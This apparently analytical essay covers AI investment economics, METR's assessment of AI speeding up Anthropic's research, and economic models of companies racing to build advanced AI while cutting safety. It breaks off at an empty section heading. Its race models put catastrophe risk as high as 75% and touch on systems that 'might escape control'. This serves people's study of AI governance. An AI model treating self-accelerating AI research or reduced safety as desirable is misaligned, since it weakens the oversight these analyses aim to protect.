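In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, which works out how much a far-sighted investor would spend on AI. A single planner stands in for all investors and maximises

W = Σ βᵗ · u(Cₜ),

where *Cₜ* is the world's consumption in year *t*, *u* is the well-being that people get from it, and β, which is below one, gives later years less weight. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research into chips and algorithms. More compute and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. The planner also decides how much compute goes to training and how much to running the AI workers that training has produced.

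In the standard version, the planner puts trillions of dollars a year into AI almost at once. A rough calculation shows why. The world produces a little over $100 trillion a year. If extra spending makes AI raise output by 30% one year sooner, the gain is over $30 trillion, and the planner will pay nearly that much. A real investor might give such a boom a 10% chance and expect to keep 5% of the gain, so the same opportunity is worth about $150 billion to them, less than Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

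The result therefore depends on the planner being confident that enough compute will automate most work, and on its counting benefits that go to everyone. It also depends on how fast industry can expand. GATE charges a penalty for raising investment quickly, and a larger penalty spreads the spending over more years. Patience matters too. In standard growth theory, households will postpone consumption only for a return of about

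r = ρ + η · g,

where ρ is their impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and growth of 20% a year, the required return is 21%. People who expect to be rich soon see little reason to save, so a higher η reduces early investment.

The formula also gives a rough check on what investors believe. In early November 2026, lenders accepted a yield of 4.86% on ten-year US government bonds, which they would not have done if most of them expected growth of that kind soon. GATE is more useful as a guide to what could justify enormous spending than as a forecast of how much companies will spend.

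### What can stop the loop

Investors may be willing to pay for more compute than suppliers can deliver. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a new chip or memory factory typically takes two to four years to build and equip. A data centre can be built in one to three years, but a large grid connection may take longer. Anthropic has therefore reserved $125–150 billion of capacity on Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company warns investors about chip shortages and about late power connections, which it attributes to permits, lawsuits and supply problems.

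Late delivery is already holding spending back. Microsoft planned to invest $50 billion in the third quarter but invested only $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. The shortfall is therefore not evidence that Microsoft had become less willing to invest.

More expensive borrowing does little to slow investment by the largest companies. The Brussels Times reports that AI-linked debt carries about 1.15 percentage points more interest than government bonds, compared with 0.78 for investment-grade debt in general. On $350 billion of bonds, the difference adds about $1.3 billion a year in interest. Chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly, so interest is a small part of their cost. A company that borrows $100 to buy chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays $23.70 a year at 6% interest and $25.00 at 8%.

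The danger is greater when lenders refuse to lend at all. This threatens neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on debt. Anthropic has deals worth up to about $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, another neocloud. If Lambda cannot secure a building in time, either side may cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal. Anthropic could then have the money for its next model but lack the chips, a risk it acknowledges in its amended filing.

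Disappointing revenue would stop the loop more thoroughly, because it would hurt every source of finance at once. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that none of 180 senior technology executives at large US companies planned to cut their AI budgets. But the survey ran from May to July 2026, before markets fell that autumn, and a customer that keeps its budget can still move to a cheaper supplier.

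Even then, development would not slow immediately. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. The $69.8 billion due under existing contracts in the year after September is about 75% more than a year of compute would cost at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A change in sentiment therefore affects orders first, new capacity a year or more later, and models after that.

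### The market fall after the midterm elections

The US elections of 3 November 2026 allow a test of whether expected policy moves capital. Democrats won control of Congress and several important state offices, and some of the winners had promised to restrict data centres. On Thursday 5 November, AI-related shares fell sharply, and the Nasdaq lost more than $2 trillion in value. NDTV, dpa-AFX's *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Regains Ground But Dow Sees Further Downside* and *Nasdaq rebounds but posts fourth straight weekly decline* (2026) give these changes:

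| | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | +0.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | +1.1% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −12.3% | +4.2% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | +2.8% |
| AMD | −17.3% | +11% |

After Friday's rebound the semiconductor index was still 8.6% below its Wednesday close.

The timing does not fit neatly with the idea that the election alone caused the selloff. Nvidia fell 3.2% on Wednesday, but Nam reports in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that investors at first sent shares higher across the board that day. There was new political news on Thursday. According to Business Standard's *Wall Street rebounds as chip stocks rally after heavy AI-related selloff*, Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, said that the state, which has a large share of US data centres, would bring in laws to protect communities from their spread. It is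 unclear whether she spoke before the selling began.

Other explanations account for the market's fragility better than for that day's fall. Higher interest rates had hurt AI companies since the summer, but the ten-year government bond yield dropped to its lowest since 9 September around the time of the sell-off, so a jump in rates did not cause the fall. The strong jobs report that raised the odds of a rate rise came out on Friday. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also mentions a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale. That could have hurt the neoclouds, but it hardly explains a 17% fall at AMD. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since 6 October, mostly before the vote. Margin calls, in which brokers demand more cash from investors who bought shares with borrowed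 money, probably made the fall larger.

The pattern of share-price falls fits a fear of slower data-centre construction. During Thursday's trading, Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2–2.5%, while the data-centre operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell more than 14%. Slower construction would reduce the operators' sales but save Amazon and Alphabet money. However, riskier shares fall further in almost any panic, so the pattern is only moderate evidence. The election probably lowered AI suppliers' expected profits, but it is uncertain how much of the fall it caused.

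Share prices cannot show how much AI development will slow. An 8.6% fall could reflect a small chance of severe restrictions or a large chance of mild ones, and part of it may come from investors demanding a higher return for risk. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk. In an extreme case, the whole world would lose 30% of that year's additions. If capacity were growing 2.5-fold a year, those additions would make up 60% of the year-end total, so the loss would lower the total by 18% and delay growth by less than three months. Repeated losses would add up, so the length of any restriction matters more than the first shock.

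A fall in share prices also doesn't mean that companies have cut their investment. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. An actual cut would be stronger evidence, but it could still result from weak revenue or late deliveries rather than the election.

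## How much AI itself speeds up AI research

AI systems can speed up AI development even if spending grows no faster and competition and rules don't change. If they make researchers twice as productive, a company gets roughly the effect of doubling its research staff without hiring anyone. An analyst who looked only at money and competition would attribute the extra progress to the wrong cause. The effect also reinforces itself, because better models speed up research, which produces better models.

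### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and records of training compute, headcount and algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

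Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR had reasons to doubt that it would find a large acceleration. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably require some other input to grow very fast.

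The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means that one year now brings about as much progress as two years did earlier, not that the models are twice as capable.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speedup of 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 technical document. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

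The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for other ways of analysing the data. These produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20% faster than the baseline METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

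The index also consists mostly of tasks that a computer or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to messier work. But the estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

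### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times its old level, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR calls the 80% share substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

METR reached this number by elimination and judgement, not experiment. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, because compute had grown steadily, which would explain steady progress but not a change of speed. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. The rest of the argument is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.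 Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit this evidence together.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

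Ruling out training compute still leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles what researchers can do and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But researchers with twice as many ideas ready to test can make good use of twice as much compute, so the company has a strong incentive to supply it. If compute also doubles, the pace of progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from AI and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

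Anthropic paid higher prices for short-term capacity in 2026, but the calculation assumes that extra compute costs no more than the compute the company already has. Anthropic may therefore have added less compute than the model implies, which would raise AI's share. The company's accounts still give Tadepalli some support. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its total compute spending grew nearly fourfold, about as fast as it had since 2023, while the part it reported for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. The accounts don't separate experiments from training runs, so the growth in research compute can't be calculated from them.

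METR and Tadepalli also disagree partly because they answer different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it useful, neither gain would have happened without AI, and METR's higher share is the right one. Tadepalli's split is more useful for estimating the effect of a limit on research compute. In his example, freezing research compute would cut the gain from 100% to 46%.

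The acceleration may also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But those models arrived a year before the acceleration METR measured, so they cannot explain it alone. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos was simply much larger than its predecessors, since it cost about five times as much to use. A larger model could bring gains forward without speeding up later progress. Zvi thinks a single jump was a defensible explanation for the public models, but that the newer internal models rule it out.

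### What developers' own measures can show

Developers also measure the effect of AI on their own work, and the results vary widely. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the amount of code that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. In a simple model where research output is the product of coding and other tasks, and coding has an exponent of one third, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). This holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

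Staff estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. If AI does 55% of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes

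0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of its former time, so it goes only twice as fast. A poll result of 12 is therefore compatible with a doubled pace, but it is compatible with many other speeds too. In a review from May, METR (2026) had already criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys for its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions.

Experiments would be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. In METR's randomised trials, early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source programmers, while newer models appeared to speed them up. The later trial probably understated the gain because some programmers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

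Anthropic's public and private accounts of the overall effect also differed. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators.

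According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

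METR's later findings do not clearly contradict Anthropic's public claim. If research sped up by a factor of 1.9 overall and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. Applying the same 80% share to the 95% interval for the overall acceleration gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4 for AI's factor. Because this range includes 2, the evidence does not establish whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, even by October.

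A result for Anthropic may not apply to its rivals, who may use AI differently or have less compute to test the ideas it produces. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its target of an AI researcher by March 2028, but this doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

### When progress can sustain itself

Doubling the pace once is not the same as starting a loop that keeps running without more people or chips. The difference depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next improvement demands. A version of the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute makes this exact:

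dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · R^λ.

As before, *A* is the quality of algorithms, λ is the return to more research, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. *R* is total research effort. Suppose that a 1% improvement in *A* raises research effort by *s*% because better AI supplies more research labour. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(sλ − β), and progress speeds up without any other new inputs when

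s · λ > β.

If the two sides are equal, algorithms improve at a steady rate. If the left side is smaller, research with AI is still faster than with people alone, but each doubling of algorithm quality takes longer than the last unless the company adds staff or compute.

Take λ = 1 and β = 0.7, and suppose that AI does all the research labour. Better algorithms let the same chips do the work of proportionally more AI researchers. If the company also increases research compute at the same rate, *s* is 1. If research compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's exponents reduce *s* to 0.55. Starting with a doubling that takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

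| Research compute | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with AI labour | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Stays fixed | 12 months | 13.3 | 14.8 | 16.4 |

The same AI systems produce an accelerating loop if compute grows and a slowing one if it stays fixed. With growing compute, quality becomes infinite in the equation after a little over five years, so some limit the equation leaves out must slow progress before then. Someone must also pay for the extra compute, so AI does not sustain this loop by itself. If compute and researchers are harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's model assumes, fixed compute holds progress back even more.

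Past data give only a loose idea of whether real research meets the condition. Dividing both sides by β shows that λ/β must exceed 1 when research compute grows with AI labour, and about 1.8 when it stays fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. If research effort grew about 3.3-fold a year, in line with OpenAI's compute and the time horizon, λ/β is just above 1. The wide interval around the 3.5-fold estimate gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 3, which includes both thresholds. The calculation is also rough because it treats compute as the only research input.

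METR's study does not measure this condition either. Testing it would require holding staff and compute constant and checking whether each new model shortened the time to the next, but Anthropic is increasing both staff and compute. AI also does not yet do all the research labour. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. As long as people have to do some essential steps, their working time limits how much improvements in AI can add to research effort.

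METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Even without these limits, each round of AI-assisted improvement can go only as fast as developers train new models and put them to work, so a waiting period before a new model may do research would slow every round.

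## Models of companies racing one another

A company could slow the loop of AI-assisted research by waiting before it uses each new model, but it may expect its rivals not to wait. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, at first for patents and more recently for AI. In their models, rivalry changes how fast companies work, and in some of them it makes companies slower.

### From patent races to the inverted U

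In models of patent races, several firms spend money to reach an invention first, and the winner gets the whole reward. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces these models back to Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). A firm that speeds up brings the reward closer and also becomes more likely to win it instead of a rival. The second gain is worth nothing to the industry as a whole, because somebody would have won the patent anyway, so racing firms may spend more than they would if they decided together. In later models, firms can see one another's progress. A firm that falls far behind may then give up, and the leader can slow down.

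Competition can also discourage research by shrinking the profits that it leads to. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined both effects in one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. Competition is measured by Δ, the share of a leader's profit that a firm gains by pulling ahead of a level rival. Δ is one half when level firms collude fully and one when price competition wipes out their profits. The firms then innovate at these rates:

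level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

lagging firm: n₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

Here π is the leader's profit and *h* is the rate at which a lagging firm catches up just by copying. More competition makes level firms innovate more, because they want to escape it. It makes lagging firms innovate less, because catching up earns them only the thin profits of a level firm. It also changes how much time industries spend in each state. With π at 0.5 and *h* at 0.3, the formulas give:

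| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's rate | Lagging firm's rate | Time with one firm ahead | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

The total rises and then falls, so the curve is called an inverted U. In this example the total varies by only about 2%, and with other values of *h* and π it only rises or only falls.

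Aghion and colleagues found a clearer inverted U in data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked close to the median industry, where margins were about 5%. Because innovation can also affect competition, they used privatisations, the European single market and competition investigations as natural experiments, and found the same shape. When they replaced patents with research spending, they again found an inverted U, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

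Frontier AI companies that keep trading the lead resemble the model's level firms, for which competition raises effort. Their position on the curve is less clear. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after paying to serve its customers, which suggests weak price competition. But it also made an operating loss, which would suggest fierce competition by the British measure. The model fits AI poorly in one respect. It assumes that a lagging firm automatically copies the leader's previous step, so leaders do no research.

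### Racing by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds to the patent race a danger to people outside the winner's market, which depends on how much care the winner took. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. All the teams have the same level of enmity *e*, which is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

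Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. When the two balance,

s = μ/(e·n), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n).

With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

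Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in most cases. With two teams, μ at 2 and full enmity, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know any capabilities has less reason to.

The model explains how rivalry moves effort away from safety, which changes the direction of development. It doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how many months a race saves.

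### Gan's model of the takeoff period

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly companies get through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* companies chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A company that does more capability research finishes sooner, but this leaves less time for safety research to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company.

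The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes. Its sum over the whole period is the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The most important quantity in the model is *V*, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*. If *V* is 8.3% a month, an extra month of delay lowers *H* by 0.083.

Suppose that all the companies are level, and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. This has three effects on its expected value:

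- The danger grows. Each company causes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so *H* rises by V/N and the company's expected value falls by that proportion.
- Its earnings come a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*.
- Its chance of winning the market improves. Besides the value *B* that each company keeps if there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a prize *M*. A month's head start multiplies a company's odds against each rival by e^k, so *k* measures how much a head start matters. Starting from a chance of 1/N, each month gained adds about k(N − 1)/N².

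To turn the better chance into a proportion of the company's expected value, multiply it by *M* and divide by M/N + B. The result is k(N − 1)p/N, where p = M/(M + NB) is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The company stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains:

V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N,

or, after multiplying by *N*,

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p.

A common rule changes both sides of this balance. When every company moves by a month together, none gains a head start, and the rule-maker counts the whole hazard instead of one company's part. The best common rule for the companies as a group therefore satisfies V = r. This condition leaves out harm to anyone else, so the rule may not be the best one for society.

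With three companies, *r* at 0.25% a month, *k* at 0.075 and *p* at 0.5, the racing threshold is

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month,

which Gan rounds to 8.3%. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least that much. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough. The difference has two parts. The hazard externality (each company ignores the danger its speed creates for the others) adds 0.5 percentage points, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5.

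| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four racing companies | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

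Cutting the research share about 800-fold makes the period less than four times as long, for two reasons. First, quadrupling research compute in the model only doubles the speed of research, so a large cut in compute slows research by a much smaller factor. Second, total compute doubles every six months, whatever the companies do with it. After 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold, so even 0.06% of it is more than all the compute available at the start.

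That growth rate of fourfold a year is faster than the worldwide growth in new chip capacity, which is 2.5-fold a year. At the slower rate, with the same research share, the period would lengthen to about 89 months. Companies that had almost stopped doing research might also buy fewer chips, which would lengthen it further.

The benefit of delay depends on what safety research achieves in the meantime. Gan assumes that each month of research cuts all later hazard by about 8%. If the research achieved nothing, a slower company would only spend more months exposed to danger. *V* would then be negative, so racing companies would not slow down, and a common rule would not slow them down either.

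### How much the calibration can show

The 18-month race is an input to the model rather than a prediction. Gan assumes that racing companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research, then picks the value of *k* that makes them choose this share. At 50%, *V* is 8.3% a month. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75% of it, so the contest must account for the rest.

This means the fit attributes research to the race even when a company has other reasons for doing it. For example, the companies' payoff excludes revenue earned during the takeoff period, so research that a real company does because customers want better models is counted as part of the race. Anthropic's accounts show that at least two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, which makes 50% look reasonable. But its revenue had grown 14-fold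 in a year, which could justify heavy research spending even without a rival.

The fitted *k* means that a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. The fitted value is not unreasonable, but Gan derives it from the assumed race, not from evidence about how AI markets reward a head start. The fit also can't estimate *k* and *p* separately because only their product affects the result, so a small prize that depends strongly on timing fits as well as a large prize that depends on it weakly.

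The AI Futures Project's worked example supplies the risk figures: a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and 40% under a regime that caps risk. These are the judgements of a few forecasters, and many experts would put the risk far lower. Gan therefore repeats the exercise with 25%, and also measures how much of the extra risk from racing comes from the contest:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
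|---|---|---|
| Racing threshold, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the risk gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they strengthen each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. In the 75% case, removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, and then removing the hazard externality cuts it to 6%. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33%, so removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points. Neither order is more correct, so the contest's share is best given as a range. Even the average of the two shares falls below half in the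 lower-risk case.

If the risk at full speed is lower still, below about 12%, no positive value of *k* fits, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push research past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%. At those risks, the model can explain the assumed speed without a prize, although companies would still go faster than under a common rule because each ignores the danger to the others.

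The fit also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then concentrated in so little time that arriving sooner reduces exposure considerably, and companies prefer either to go as fast as they can or to almost stop. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails across a good part of the plausible range. If *k* stays at 0.075, companies in a 12-month takeoff raise research to the 95% limit and finish in 9.4 months.

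### Restraint by one company, and open publication

If only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the risk remains because the restrained company caused only a third of the hazard. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61%. It falls slightly further because they slow down a little, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%.

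The effect on pace is even smaller. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, rivals at 35% finish after about 20 months, so the company's slowdown delays the first arrival by two months. The company itself arrives four years later. It also has little reason to keep its promise, because at such low speeds another month of delay avoids much less hazard than the 8.3% a racing company demands.

When one company slows slightly, its rivals don't always slow too. They face weaker competition for the prize but are also more likely to win it, which changes what a further head start is worth to them. They slow if M/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. In the main calibration, both sides equal 3, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

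Raising safety standards reduces risk less if companies' speed isn't also limited. If every company had to use 25% of its compute for safety, racing companies would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra compute from customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If research were also subject to a common limit, the risk would be 4%.

Open publication works much better in the model. If every company publishes all its capability findings at once, they all work from one shared frontier. No company can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because one company's extra research has only 1/N of its usual effect on both the shared frontier and the shared danger. The company therefore weighs V/N against r/N, which gives V = r, the same condition as under a common rule.

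Real publication would fall short of this. If companies delayed publication or withheld some findings, part of the head start would return. Foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model also averages the companies' research instead of adding it up, so three companies that share everything advance no faster than one working alone. In practice, pooled discoveries would probably speed up everyone's research, so open publication could shorten the takeoff period even as it removed the race.

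### When companies split resources or learn from each other

In Gan's model, every new company has its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed as the number of firms grows. Each firm divides its scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so total speed and risk both rise.

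Above a certain number of firms, the race continues even though its expected value is negative. Suppose, for example, that success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 120 in a disaster, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 10, so it wouldn't start. But if a rival is going to build the system anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60, because a disaster would hit it too. If joining gives it an even chance of winning and doesn't change the risk of disaster, its expected loss falls to 35. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* connects this with company leaders who warn about advanced AI while investing billions in it.

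The effect of resources on risk reverses at the same cutoff. More resources per firm always bring the breakthrough forward. But according to UChicago News, when there are few firms, extra resources can also make the outcome safer, because firms then have enough to pursue both speed and safety. A limit on compute could therefore slow development and still raise the risk.

The paper's model also gives a more optimistic result than Gan's when a single company shows restraint. If one firm can convincingly commit to a safer approach, its competitors should respond by slowing down, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. A government that wanted to rely on one careful company to slow the others would need to know which model is closer to the truth, but there is little evidence to decide between them.

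Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies with a technology that may be unsafe. Each can release it immediately, or test it first and decide later. A company that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows. But the rival also learns from that release whether the technology is safe, because systems built in similar ways tend to have the same faults.

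Suppose that both systems are safe or both are unsafe, with a 40% chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods for whoever serves the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 2 and is then withdrawn. If both companies release at once and share the market, each expects

½ × (0.6 − 0.8) + ½ × 0.6 = 0.2.

If one company waits while its rival releases, it enters the market only after learning that the system is safe. The value of waiting is therefore the probability that the system is safe, here 0.6, times the market share the first company leaves. When the first company keeps 60% of the market, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the second company prefers to wait. When the first company keeps 70%, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and both release at once.

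Choi and colleagues find that as risk rises, companies go from releasing the technology too early to releasing it too late or not at all, compared with what would maximise their joint profit. At very high risk, no company releases it early, whether they compete or cooperate. Early release is more likely when the first mover has a large advantage and when the systems are similar. Companies may also release early only because each expects the other to. The model explains the timing of release but not the pace of research, because it assumes development is finished. It also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, which is a strong assumption for a system that might escape control.

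### When companies can pace themselves

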